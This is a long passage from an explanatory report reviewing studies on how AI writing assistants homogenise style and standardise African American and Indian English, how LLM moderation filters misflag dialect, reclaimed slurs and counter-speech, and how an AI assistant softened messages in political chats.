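| News, 25 authors | LUAR | 71.0% | 70.0% | 1.0 |

GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash produced similar losses on the blogs and emails, between 52.5 and 60.5 points with LUAR. The news articles are different because each journalist covered a fixed subject, such as oil, and a program can recognise the journalist by that subject however much an assistant changes the prose.

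In a test with 20 bloggers, LUAR identified every blogger from eight original posts, but its accuracy levelled off at about 50% with rewritten posts, however many it received. This suggests that rewriting does more than add random noise, which should have averaged out over more posts.

Like Sourati's programs, these learned only from original messages, so retraining them on rewritten ones might recover part of the loss. It probably wouldn't recover all of it, because the rewritten messages had also become harder to tell apart from one another. The study tested computers, not friends or colleagues, who have other clues to who wrote a message. Some writers, such as whistleblowers, have good reason to want an IER of 66.5.

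### Which changes kept more variety

The lightest edits lowered the programs' scores the least. When Qwen corrected only grammar and spelling, the score of the program that counts letters and words fell by 5.0 points on the blogs instead of 38.5, and by 3.7 on the emails, a drop that could be due to chance. A conventional grammar checker that doesn't generate text lowered LUAR's score on the blogs by 15 points, compared with 66.5 for the full rewrite. The light users' essays on money fit this pattern.

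Asking the assistant to preserve the author's voice was less effective. With that instruction, the simpler program lost less of its ability to recognise authors, but LUAR still lost most of its ability. A writer who wants to keep a personal style is better off limiting what the tool may change than asking it to preserve that style.

Writers can also undo some of the sameness if they have a reason to. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran two randomised trials in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote a sales pitch for a camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini however they liked. Half could earn a bonus if their text was among the most original, and the rest could earn one based on quality.

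Most people with AI asked it for at least one complete draft (91% in the story trial and 83% in the pitch trial), and the drafts were very similar. Many of the story drafts began with "I woke up". People's edits restored much of the lost diversity, even without a reward for originality. AI users rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches than those rewarded for quality. The difference was in the same direction for stories, but it could have been due to chance. With either reward, AI users' writing was still less varied than that of people writing without AI.

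The people rewarded for originality kept using the AI but copied less of its text. In the story trial, they spent up to 50% more time writing prompts, but diversity didn't rise to match, so the variety seems to have come mainly from their own edits. Their work scored somewhat lower on technical quality. The people most familiar with AI relied on it more and wrote more alike.

How far this applies to other settings depends on whether writers there benefit from standing out. Unlike a complaint to a bank, a college application has to stand out. On LinkedIn, AI-assisted posts get slightly more engagement, so writers may even have an incentive to sound alike.

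Another approach is to change the assistant. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, had people write one argumentative and one creative essay with no AI, with a single general assistant, or with a pair of assistants in specialised roles. AI help improved the essays, and the pair preserved a wider range of ideas across writers than the single assistant. But the two assistants in the pair had different roles and ran on different models, so either difference could explain the wider range.

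Giving an AI different roles may alone be enough to keep stories diverse. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment by giving writers plots from a set of 300 that an AI had written as 10 different characters. The resulting stories were as diverse as those by people working alone, and some evidence suggested that they were more diverse when writers received just one plot. This is the only one of these remedies that matched the diversity of unaided writing, and it worked because the researchers had planned the variety in advance.

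Ordinary users who each pick their own chatbot can't count on the same result. Dolan describes an experiment by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which 22 commercial chatbots gave answers that were much more alike than those of 102 people. Increasing the randomness of the chatbots' output turned it into nonsense before it became varied enough. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies have covered only a few fixed combinations of assistants, tasks and users, so a design that works for eight-sentence stories may not work for a newspaper's comment section.

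## Indian English, African American English and suggestions that standardise

If an assistant pulls everyone's writing towards one style, people who already write in that style lose the least. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether that style is Western. They recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 lifelong residents of the United States.

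Each participant completed four tasks in English. They wrote at least 50 words on a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival or holiday, and they wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The team included the email to bring out values that people express without naming them. The team randomly assigned 36 Indians and 29 Americans to write with autocomplete from GPT-4o, and the rest wrote without it.

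The first food the assistant suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. It did this without the kind of hidden instruction to take a side that the assistants in the experiments on opinions had.

### What Indian writers gained and lost

The suggestions cut the average time per task from 278 to 180 seconds in India (35%) and from 232 to 161 seconds in the United States (30%). The difference between the countries could be due to chance. The paper nevertheless concludes that Americans benefited more, because their writing speed per accepted suggestion was higher. That measure divides a writer's total speed, rather than the gain in speed, by the number of suggestions accepted, so people who accept many tend to score lower. Indians took more of their text from the assistant (53%) than Americans did (42%).

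An Indian participant writing without AI described Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Laxmi with family, light earthen lamps and worship cows. Another, writing with AI, called it "a time filled with happiness and warmth" and mentioned family gatherings, new clothes, gifts, lamps and fireworks, but not worship. Since different people wrote the two essays, the second participant might have left out worship even without AI.

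The choice of subject changed less. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI chose Christmas, as did five of the 36 who wrote with it, almost the same share.

### Western convergence or convergence in general

To compare essays, the team turned each one into an embedding of 3,072 numbers and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair on the same topic:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two embeddings and adding up the products, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the embeddings. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it.

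That rise could mean that Indians wrote more like Americans, or that both groups moved towards a bland style that belonged to neither. Essays within each country also became more alike, which is consistent with the second explanation. The team therefore compared Indians who had AI with Americans who didn't. Their essays were 0.22 standard deviations more similar than when neither group had AI. When only the Americans had AI, the increase was 0.12.

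This suggests a stronger pull towards American writing, but Indians also accepted more of the AI's text, so they would have moved further towards any style it offered. Agarwal and colleagues count the heavier use as part of the cultural effect, which is reasonable if the question is what such a product does in India. But the result doesn't show how American GPT-4o's own style is. The significance tests treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent although only 118 people wrote them, so I would not rely much on the gap between 0.22 and 0.12.

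The vocabulary results indicate more clearly which group's writing moved toward the other's. Without AI, distinct words made up a smaller share of Indians' writing than of Americans'. With AI, the Indians' share rose to the American level, while the Americans' share did not change.

The team also trained a program to tell Indian essays from American ones. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on essays written without AI to 83.5% on those written with it. On the emails, which had no mentions of food or festivals to identify the writer's country, it fell from 82.9% to 60%, not much better than the 55% it could have achieved by always guessing "Indian". Better grammar doesn't explain the convergence, because the number of errors fell by a similar amount in both countries.

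### How six models continue tweets in African American English

Autocomplete suggests words that a model predicts are likely to come next, so a model that assigns dialect a low probability will tend to suggest standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests six open models from Google, Mistral, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Meta for this tendency. It uses 17,479 tweets that earlier researchers had linked to African American users by location. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into standard English, and the team split both versions at matching points into an opening and an ending.

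For example, after the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", a model could continue with "Imma stay in my room" or "I'm going to stay in my room". Five of the six models preferred the standard ending.

The audit uses three measures of preference. One is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words at each step. After dialect openings, all six models had lower perplexity for the standard endings.

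Another measure compares probabilities after both kinds of opening:

- b(standard) = log P(standard ending | standard opening) − log P(dialect ending | standard opening)
- b(dialect) = log P(dialect ending | dialect opening) − log P(standard ending | dialect opening)
- bias = average of b(standard) − b(dialect)

A model that matched both varieties equally well would score zero. If a model favoured the standard ending by 30 after a standard opening, and by 10 after a dialect opening, where the dialect ending would have matched, its bias would be 30 − (−10), or 40. All six models had a positive bias.

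These two measures probably overstate the preference, because Gemini wrote the standard endings and people wrote the dialect ones. Machine-written text is usually easier for LLMs to predict than human writing, and some AI detectors rely on this difference.

For the remaining measure, the team asked each model to pick the better of the two endings, and the results were less uniform. After dialect openings, Phi-4 chose the dialect ending 40% of the time and Gemma 3 chose it 63% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 chose the two endings about equally often. When the team cut the tweets at a different point, Phi-4's figure rose to 60%. The team attributes the change to endings that no longer fitted the opening grammatically, and treats the probability measure as the main one.

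On that measure, the bias in all six models was strongest for tweets with features of sentence structure, above all negative concord, in which several negative words express a single negation ("ain't nobody"). Markers before the verb, as in "she done finished", came next. Habitual "be", as in "they be raising the rent", had a smaller effect. The ranking comes from comparing different tweets, so their other features may explain part of it.

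### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The audit also tests a remedy called activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model uses to represent the text so far. The team fed each model 7,000 pairs of openings and subtracted the activations for the standard version from those for the dialect version. The average of these differences gives a direction from standard English towards dialect.

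To choose where to apply it, the team scrambled the dialect words in other tweets, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. They selected the four layers whose restoration moved the model most towards dialect endings. When the model runs, each of those layers gets a push:

new activations = old activations + β × w × v

Here v is the direction, w is larger for layers that mattered more in the scrambling test, and β sets the overall strength.

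The table shows how often each model chose the dialect ending after a dialect opening. The prompt contained four worked examples. Fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

| Model | Unchanged | Prompt with examples | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39% | 45% | 45% | 58% |
| Phi-3 | 33% | 43% | 43% | 57% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 30% | 36% | 42% | 50% |
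| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 44% | 52% | 51% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 | 43% | 48% | 52% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 48% | 54% | 65% |

Steering ranked first for every model and hardly changed the choices after standard openings, though it made Phi-3 noticeably worse at predicting standard text. A plain instruction to judge only by meaning and ignore dialect-specific wording, given without examples, had less effect than the prompt in the table. However, that instruction gave the model no reason to match the writer's dialect. Gemma 3's starting figure is also 20 points lower than in the main audit. The team used separate samples, but such a large gap is another reason to treat the multiple-choice scores cautiously.

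Human judgments support the method more directly. Three native speakers on the research team compared steered and unsteered endings for 200 tweets without knowing which was which. They judged the steered ending the better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered one in 10%. They also called 35% of the unsteered endings exaggerated, compared with 5% of the steered ones, which suggests that an unsteered model can caricature the dialect as well as standardise it.

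### Filtered training text and reward models

One likely cause is the text that models learn from. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used a classifier to search 12 open collections of training text for African American English. It found the dialect in 0.007% of the documents in RedPajama. The share was 0.18% in a later, lightly filtered version, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text.

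Developers filter web pages to remove spam, abuse and poor writing. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters on a sample of web text, and 13 were more likely to remove dialect than standard English. In another collection, C4, they found that a list of banned words removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those classified as dialect.

The classifier makes many mistakes. Native speakers who checked a sample from C4 found dialect features in fewer than half of the texts it had flagged, and many of the rest were search terms or the names of rappers. They thought that 51% of the filtered texts that did contain dialect were probably not by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. Training a model on more text like this could therefore teach it a caricature of the dialect. The banned-word list partly worked as intended, since it removed many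 texts that the annotators considered stereotyped or unfit for a model to imitate.

A later stage of training may add to the effect. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores possible answers, to teach an LLM which ones people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used rules to convert 1,843 test questions and answers into African American English, then tested 17 reward models on both versions. On average, the models' scores matched the recorded preference 4 percentage points less often in the dialect. One model correctly scored a refusal higher when someone asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but scored an answer that gave a PIN higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

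All 17 reward models also scored standard replies above dialect replies, even when the question was in dialect. An LLM trained with such scores would learn to answer in standard English. But the dialect replies were produced by rule-based conversion and may have read unnaturally, which could have lowered their scores. When real dialect texts were compared with human translations into standard English, nine models scored the dialect higher, six scored it lower and two showed no clear preference. Reward models normally score replies to a question, and these texts had none, so neither test firmly establishes whether the models favour standard English.

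Dialect is not penalised at every stage, either. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two small open models refused fewer requests on sensitive topics when the instruction was in African American English, but gave less sanitised answers. The researchers wrote that instruction themselves, so real speakers might get different results.

These studies examine training data, reward models and finished models separately. Nobody has yet followed one model through every stage, with and without the filters, to show how much each stage contributes to the suggestions a writer sees.

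### What Black users want

For *Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), researchers interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use Google Docs and ChatGPT. Participants felt hurt and alienated when the tools failed to recognise names and expressions common in their communities. Yet many valued help sounding professional, and some felt uncomfortable when the AI tried to write in their dialect, because they wondered what it had assumed about them and why.

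A larger survey found similarly mixed preferences. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English an AI should use in different settings. Respondents tended to want standard English for email. In casual settings they were more open to dialect, and many wanted a switch so they could choose for themselves. They were more willing to let the system detect their dialect in text messages than elsewhere.

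People have practical reasons to want standard English. Sandoval and colleagues point to discrimination at work and in schools against people whose speech or writing identifies them as Black. Online, moderation filters are more likely to flag dialect as abuse than standard English. A writer may reasonably ask a tool to remove dialect to improve their chances of getting an interview or to keep a post from being taken down.

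The objection to imitation has mixed support. Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans rate endings written by people and by three LLMs, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). For interview transcripts, GPT-4o mini's endings scored 1.18 for containing dialect features, while the speakers' own words scored 0.18. The team takes such scores as a sign of authenticity, but a model that sounds more like the dialect than its speakers do may be exaggerating it. On average, raters did not find most of the AI text mocking, except for Llama 3's tweets, which scored 0.14 for mockery, compared with −0.79 for the human ones. Mire and colleagues also cite an experiment in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

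None of this justifies standardising everything by default. Someone who asks for a standard version of a job application has considered who will read it. A tool that standardises by default makes the same changes to a text message to a cousin, and the writer has to notice and undo them. Discomfort with tools imitating dialect doesn't justify the default either, because a grammar checker can leave "ain't nobody" alone without producing any dialect. A tool that rewrites hostile messages could likewise remove the insult and keep the dialect.

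Autocomplete is harder to design because it has to offer words in some variety of English. Suggesting dialect to every user would replace one imposed default with another, and automatic detection can guess wrongly about who is typing. A visible switch, set separately for email and private messages, fits the survey answers better. Many people will never change it, though, so the company's initial setting will still matter. Agarwal and colleagues suggest asking users for samples of their writing. Suggestions could then be based on how each person writes instead of on a stereotype of their group, but users would have to do some work first and give the company more of their text.

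## Moderation filters that mistake dialect and protest for abuse

A writer can reject a writing assistant's suggestion in standard English, but can't stop a platform's filter from removing a post written in dialect. In 2019, two research teams found that classifiers trained to detect abuse were much more likely to flag African American English than other English. Platforms are now replacing these classifiers with LLMs, which have some of the same faults and make one of them worse.

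### What annotators didn't know about the tweets

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled to train hate speech classifiers. In both, the more a tweet's words resembled African American English, the more likely crowdworkers were to label it offensive or abusive (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35).

The team then trained a classifier on each collection. One classifier wrongly labelled 46% of the harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English typical of white users. It also wrongly labelled about 8% of the offensive or hateful tweets in white users' English as harmless, but only 1% of those in African American English.

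That collection came from searching Twitter for terms in a hate speech database, so even its harmless tweets were easy to mistake for abuse. In a more ordinary set of 56 million tweets, the gap was smaller, but both classifiers still labelled the dialect offensive or abusive about twice as often. Perspective made similar mistakes. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a 6% chance of being toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" a 95% chance, though the two mean the same thing in African American English.

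The annotators who labeled comments for Perspective saw only the text. To test whether more context would change the labels, Sap and colleagues had new crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets. Some saw only the tweet, some were also told its likely dialect, and others were asked to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. That share fell to 33.1% among workers told the likely dialect and to 30.1% among those asked to consider race.

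Knowing the dialect didn't significantly change whether the workers themselves took offence. The team acknowledges that some may also have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the labels clearly depended on whether annotators knew the dialect, which they often don't, and collecting more labels in the same way would reproduce the problem.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern in classifiers trained on five collections. One classifier labelled 17% of tweets by likely speakers of African American English as offensive, compared with 6.5% of those by users of white-aligned English. Because the two groups may use certain words at different rates, the researchers also compared tweets that shared a keyword. Among tweets containing a common variant of the n-word, most of the gaps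 shrank, and some classifiers were slightly more likely to label the white-aligned tweets as hate speech. Among tweets containing "bitch", one classifier still labelled 7.4% of the black-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of the white-aligned ones.

Vocabulary therefore explains only part of the gap. The exact size of the bias is uncertain because nobody had checked by hand which tweets in the large samples were abusive.

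Expert annotators do not necessarily prevent this bias. Feminist and anti-racist activists labeled one of the five collections, and the classifier trained on it still flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that people with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Their labels can therefore teach a classifier to flag Black users and overlook abuse against them. The paper also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts matched these people's ratings better than other people's.

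### How many harmless posts a filter removes

A false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that a filter wrongly flags. Because most posts are harmless, even a low rate can mean that most of the posts a filter removes are harmless. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 posts are abusive and that a filter removes 80% of them, or 400. If it also removes 5% of the 9,500 harmless posts, or 475, then 46% of its removals are correct (400 out of 875). At a false positive rate of 10%, it removes 950 harmless posts, and 30% of its removals are correct (400 out of 1,350).

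The lower half of the table repeats the calculation for a platform where only 100 of the 10,000 posts are abusive.

| Abusive posts | False positive rate | Abusive posts removed | Harmless posts removed | Correct removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 500 | 10% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 100 | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 100 | 10% | 80 | 990 | 7% |

The lower half is probably closer to ordinary social media. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse.

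If a filter wrongly removes 5% of harmless posts in standard English and 10% in a dialect, someone who writes 20 harmless posts a month would lose one on average in standard English and two in the dialect. A dialect speaker could avoid the extra loss only by switching to standard English.

Applying the same cut-off to everyone can still treat groups unequally if the scores are biased. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) gives an example in which an older open classifier scored "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" at 0.68 and the same sentence with "Muslim" at 0.90. A platform with a cut-off of 0.7 would remove only the second sentence.

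### The same word in attack and in solidarity

HateCheck, a public set of test sentences, includes "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights." The first uses "queer" to belittle someone, and the second uses it to claim a shared cause. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes such sentences as sharing a form but differing in function, meaning what a message does. A filter that reacts only to the word "queer" will flag both sentences or neither.

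The team tested five open systems in eleven languages on two groups of HateCheck sentences. The harmless group used vocabulary typical of hate speech, for example to deny a hateful claim or quote one and object to it. The hateful group contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. A system that relied on alarming words would tend to misclassify both groups.

Each system's score is the probability that it ranks a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. In English, a keyword list scored 0.43 and a conventional toxicity classifier 0.52. The best of three guard models, which are LLMs trained to judge whether text breaks safety rules, scored 0.87. On the same sentences, individual native speakers averaged 0.99 in balanced accuracy, which equals this score when judgments are yes-or-no.

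In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were guard models in French, where annotators had called 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. These three results therefore reflect disputed examples more than good moderation.

All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour online. Sabadin is its founder and chief executive, Harding is a co-founder, and Kingston is a senior advisor. They argue that filters should look for harmful behaviour instead of harmful words, an approach the company is developing, but acknowledge they haven't tested whether it works better. Their evidence against existing systems is stronger than their case for the alternative, because the systems and sentences are public and the team has released its code.

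The test is also harder than everyday moderation. Its sentences are deliberately difficult, and developers built the guard models to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, found similar problems when they tested eight LLMs and moderation systems on 300 posts, about half of them from Twitter, that contained one of three slurs. People from the communities concerned had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The study measured each system's agreement with the majority judgment using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, only one system scored above zero, at 0.04. WildGuard, another guard model designed for chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use.

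The annotators had an advantage because they were asked to assume that the author belonged to the group, and a filter usually doesn't have that information. The general-purpose models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Gemma 2, are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Chance and Chang also tried explaining the distinction to the systems. They added a sentence to the hate speech policy of ShieldGemma, a Google guard model, saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. The model's average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its judgments matched the annotators' more often, mainly because it scored everything lower, but it was also more likely to miss real abuse. For two of the general-purpose models, adding definitions made the judgments worse.

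### Why one error rate can mislead

The next table gives results from Sabadin and colleagues for three languages. Each cell shows the share of harmless sentences the system flagged, followed by the share of hateful sentences it missed. The Hindi sentences are in Latin letters, as people often write Hindi online.

| System | English | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 53% / 61% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
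| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

The keyword list matched nothing in Hindi because its Hindi entries are in a different script from the test sentences. It missed every hateful sentence, but would get a perfect score in an audit that reported only false positives. Qwen3Guard misses more than three-quarters of the hate in Hindi, yet in the same audit it would appear to treat Hindi speakers best of all.

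Audits that count only missed abuse don't measure how often a filter flags harmless speech. PolyGuard misses almost no hate in English, but it also flags most of the harmless sentences.

Making a filter less sensitive means it removes less harmless dialect, but it also catches less abuse aimed at the people who speak that dialect. Making it more sensitive has the reverse effect. Neither adjustment helps a filter that can't tell the two apart. PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. Native speakers classified those Arabic sentences with a balanced accuracy of 0.86, so the sentences were not unusually hard to interpret.

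Larger models don't automatically close the gap. In nine of the languages, the average ranking score rose from 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8B version. The average hides how uneven the improvement was, since the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi.

### LLMs that react to the word "you"

Perspective is about to close, and LLMs are the obvious replacement for researchers and platforms that need to score comments. In *“You” Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested how the choice of scoring tool affects the results. They used 1.25 million comments from news sites, each already rated by several people, and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic.

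Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that human raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no second-person words and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater, judged against the other raters, flagged 6% and 10%. Detoxify, an older classifier that stood in for Perspective, flagged 3% and 8%.

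Part of this difference arises because Haiku flags more comments overall. It called 22% of all comments toxic, while the team had set Detoxify to flag 7.6%, the same share as the raters. When the team made seven LLMs flag about as many comments as the raters did, the LLMs were still 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a harmless comment with at least four second-person words as one with none, compared with 3.2 times for Detoxify. Detoxify, the older classifier, therefore has a similar relative bias, but that bias affects far fewer harmless comments than Haiku's does at its normal setting.

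Second-person words such as "you" are themselves part of the reason Haiku flags harmless comments. When the researchers replaced three of these words in a harmless comment, the chance that Haiku would flag it fell by 13 percentage points. They changed only the pronouns, so the drop can't be explained by other rudeness that the raters might have missed.

The human labels can also be questioned. No rater called the comment "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic. I would call it an insult, and changing "you" to "they" makes it less of an attack on the reader. Some of Haiku's false positives may therefore be reasonable, though it is harder to defend a system that flags a reading recommendation.

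The bias matters for debate because people say "you" when they answer each other. Among harmless comments, a second-person word appears in 23% of those that start a thread and 61% of those at least six replies down. A filter based on Haiku would be more likely to remove replies from a long exchange than standalone statements.

Relying on Haiku's ratings would also lead researchers to conclude that online arguments become more toxic as reply threads get deeper. In Haiku's ratings, the share of toxic comments rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while in human ratings it falls slightly, by 0.12 points.

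The false rise became steeper when the researchers told Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic, and steeper still when they let the model reason at length before answering. Showing Haiku the comment that a reply was answering also made the rise worse. The corpora were all in English, and the only commercial LLMs tested were from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

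### Replies that quote abuse in order to object to it

Counter-speech challenges hateful speech and often has to repeat some of it. A person might post an insult they have received to show what they put up with, or write that nobody should call refugees vermin. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) attributes many wrongful removals to systems that don't distinguish using a hateful phrase from mentioning it. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the small version of Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of the counter-speech.

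Commercial services have the same weakness. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five of them, including services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. They flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs, but missed indirect hate speech, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people.

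Together, these two errors can favor one side of an argument. One example in the paper is a claim that the amount of melanin in people's skin correlates with their worth. It contains no slur and names no race. Suppose somebody replies, "So you think black people are worth less than you?" The reply names the group, restates the hateful claim and addresses its author as "you", and each of these makes a false flag more likely. A filter could then remove the objection and leave the racist claim unanswered. The discussion would include a narrower range of views and be no less hostile to the people under attack.

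An exemption for counter-speech would create its own problems. According to the 2024 paper, people tend to challenge their political opponents' posts more than their own side's, and some use counter-speech to harass. Anyone who learned that quotation marks protected a post could also spread abuse by putting it in quotation marks. A moderator has to judge who is quoting whom, and why, which often requires reading the rest of the conversation.

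Besides counter-speech, dissent includes protest against a government or an employer, which may just be angry and not name any vulnerable group. A site that removed everything scoring above 0.8 for toxicity would delete the Reddit comment "How stupid are these politicians!!", which scored 0.83. Tests built around hate speech can't measure how often filters remove this kind of protest, because their harmless sentences are mostly about the groups that hate speech targets.

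But keyword filters that ignore context can do political damage. Sabadin and colleagues cite AfriHate, a project that collected hate speech in fifteen African languages. Its researchers point to documented cases of censorship by such filters in the global South, and to cases where moderation was absent.

Another cited study found that a widely used toxicity scorer rated a significant number of prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often exchange mock insults, which help members of their community cope with real hostility. The white nationalists could score lower because the scorer measured how rude the words were, not what the people using them intended.

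### What targets lose without a filter

None of this means that platforms should switch off their filters. Abuse also silences people, since its targets may stop posting or leave, so a platform that never removed anything would not necessarily have more kinds of people posting. Hartmann and colleagues cite research that links unmoderated abuse to a loss of safety and trust, and hate speech to exclusion, discrimination and violence.

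The stakes have been much higher in some countries. Sabadin and colleagues cite an independent assessment that Facebook commissioned from the organisation BSR, which concluded in 2018 that the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite Amnesty International's finding that during the war in northern Ethiopia, Meta's algorithms amplified posts against Tigrayans while its systems failed to respond properly to those posts. In both cases, the people most at risk spoke languages that the moderation systems handled badly.

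Relying on human moderators alone would be slow. Hartmann and colleagues describe outsourced moderators who earn as little as $1.80 an hour and develop serious mental health problems from what they have to read. Human moderators also share many of the biases that classifiers learn from annotators.

A filter can still be useful if it selects posts for people to check instead of removing them. In the first row of the table of 10,000 posts, moderators who read only the 875 flagged posts would find 400 of the 500 abusive ones, compared with about 44 if they read 875 posts at random. They could also leave up the 475 harmless posts among those flagged, if they recognised them as harmless. Sap's experiment suggests that moderators should at least know the likely dialect of each post, and Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to reviewers who speak the language.

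Reviewers who see only flagged posts can't catch the abuse that a filter misses. In Arabic, Qwen3Guard 8B missed 63% of the hateful sentences, so reviewers working from its list would see only 37% of them. To catch the rest, platforms would need to let users report what the filter missed and have enough Arabic-speaking moderators to read the reports.

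## AI that softens political arguments between opponents

A moderation filter can remove an angry message, hide it or let it through. An assistant that acts before the message is sent could instead suggest calmer wording without changing the argument. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of this idea in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*.

In October 2022, researchers paired 1,574 Americans for online chats about gun laws. One partner in each pair wanted stricter laws, and the other thought the laws were about right or too strict. In roughly two-thirds of the conversations, one partner had a GPT-3 assistant. It intervened at that person's first message of more than four words and at every other turn after that, whether or not the message was rude.

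Each time, the assistant offered three versions of the message. One restated the partner's point to show the writer had understood it. Another acknowledged that the partner could reasonably hold a different view, with phrases such as "I can see you care a lot about this issue". The third was simply more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original. Writers chose an AI version about two-thirds of the time.

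Afterwards, everyone rated the conversation, including how heard and understood they had felt. They also answered questions about what the team calls democratic reciprocity, a willingness to let opponents state their case and to take it seriously. One item was "I respect the opinions of people who disagree with me on gun regulation".

The assistant mainly benefited the people its users were talking to. When it had intervened at least once, these partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did, and scored about 2.5 points higher on reciprocity. In chats long enough for all four planned interventions, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. This doesn't prove that more interventions have a larger effect, because people who stay in a long chat with an opponent may already be more responsive to courtesy.

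The users themselves didn't rate the conversation significantly higher, though their reciprocity rose about as much as their partners'. When the team contacted participants again nearly three months later, it found no sign that any of the effects had lasted.

### Unchanged opinions and weaker arguments

People's views on gun laws changed no more in chats with the assistant than in chats without it. Argyle and colleagues find this reassuring, and it is good evidence that the assistant didn't covertly persuade anyone. But people could have kept their opinions and still sent their opponents weaker arguments.

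Suppose a participant types "Background checks are useless, my cousin bought his gun from a guy in a parking lot." The assistant suggests "I understand why background checks matter to you, but I'm not sure they would work." The participant sends that, and later gives the same answers about gun laws as before. But the partner never learns about the cousin, and reads that the participant is unsure background checks would work, when the participant had originally called them useless.

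The AI versions that replaced 899 original messages contained more positive emotion, acknowledgement, agreement and hedging than the originals. Because hedging weakens a claim, these results suggest that the assistant softened some positions as well as the tone.

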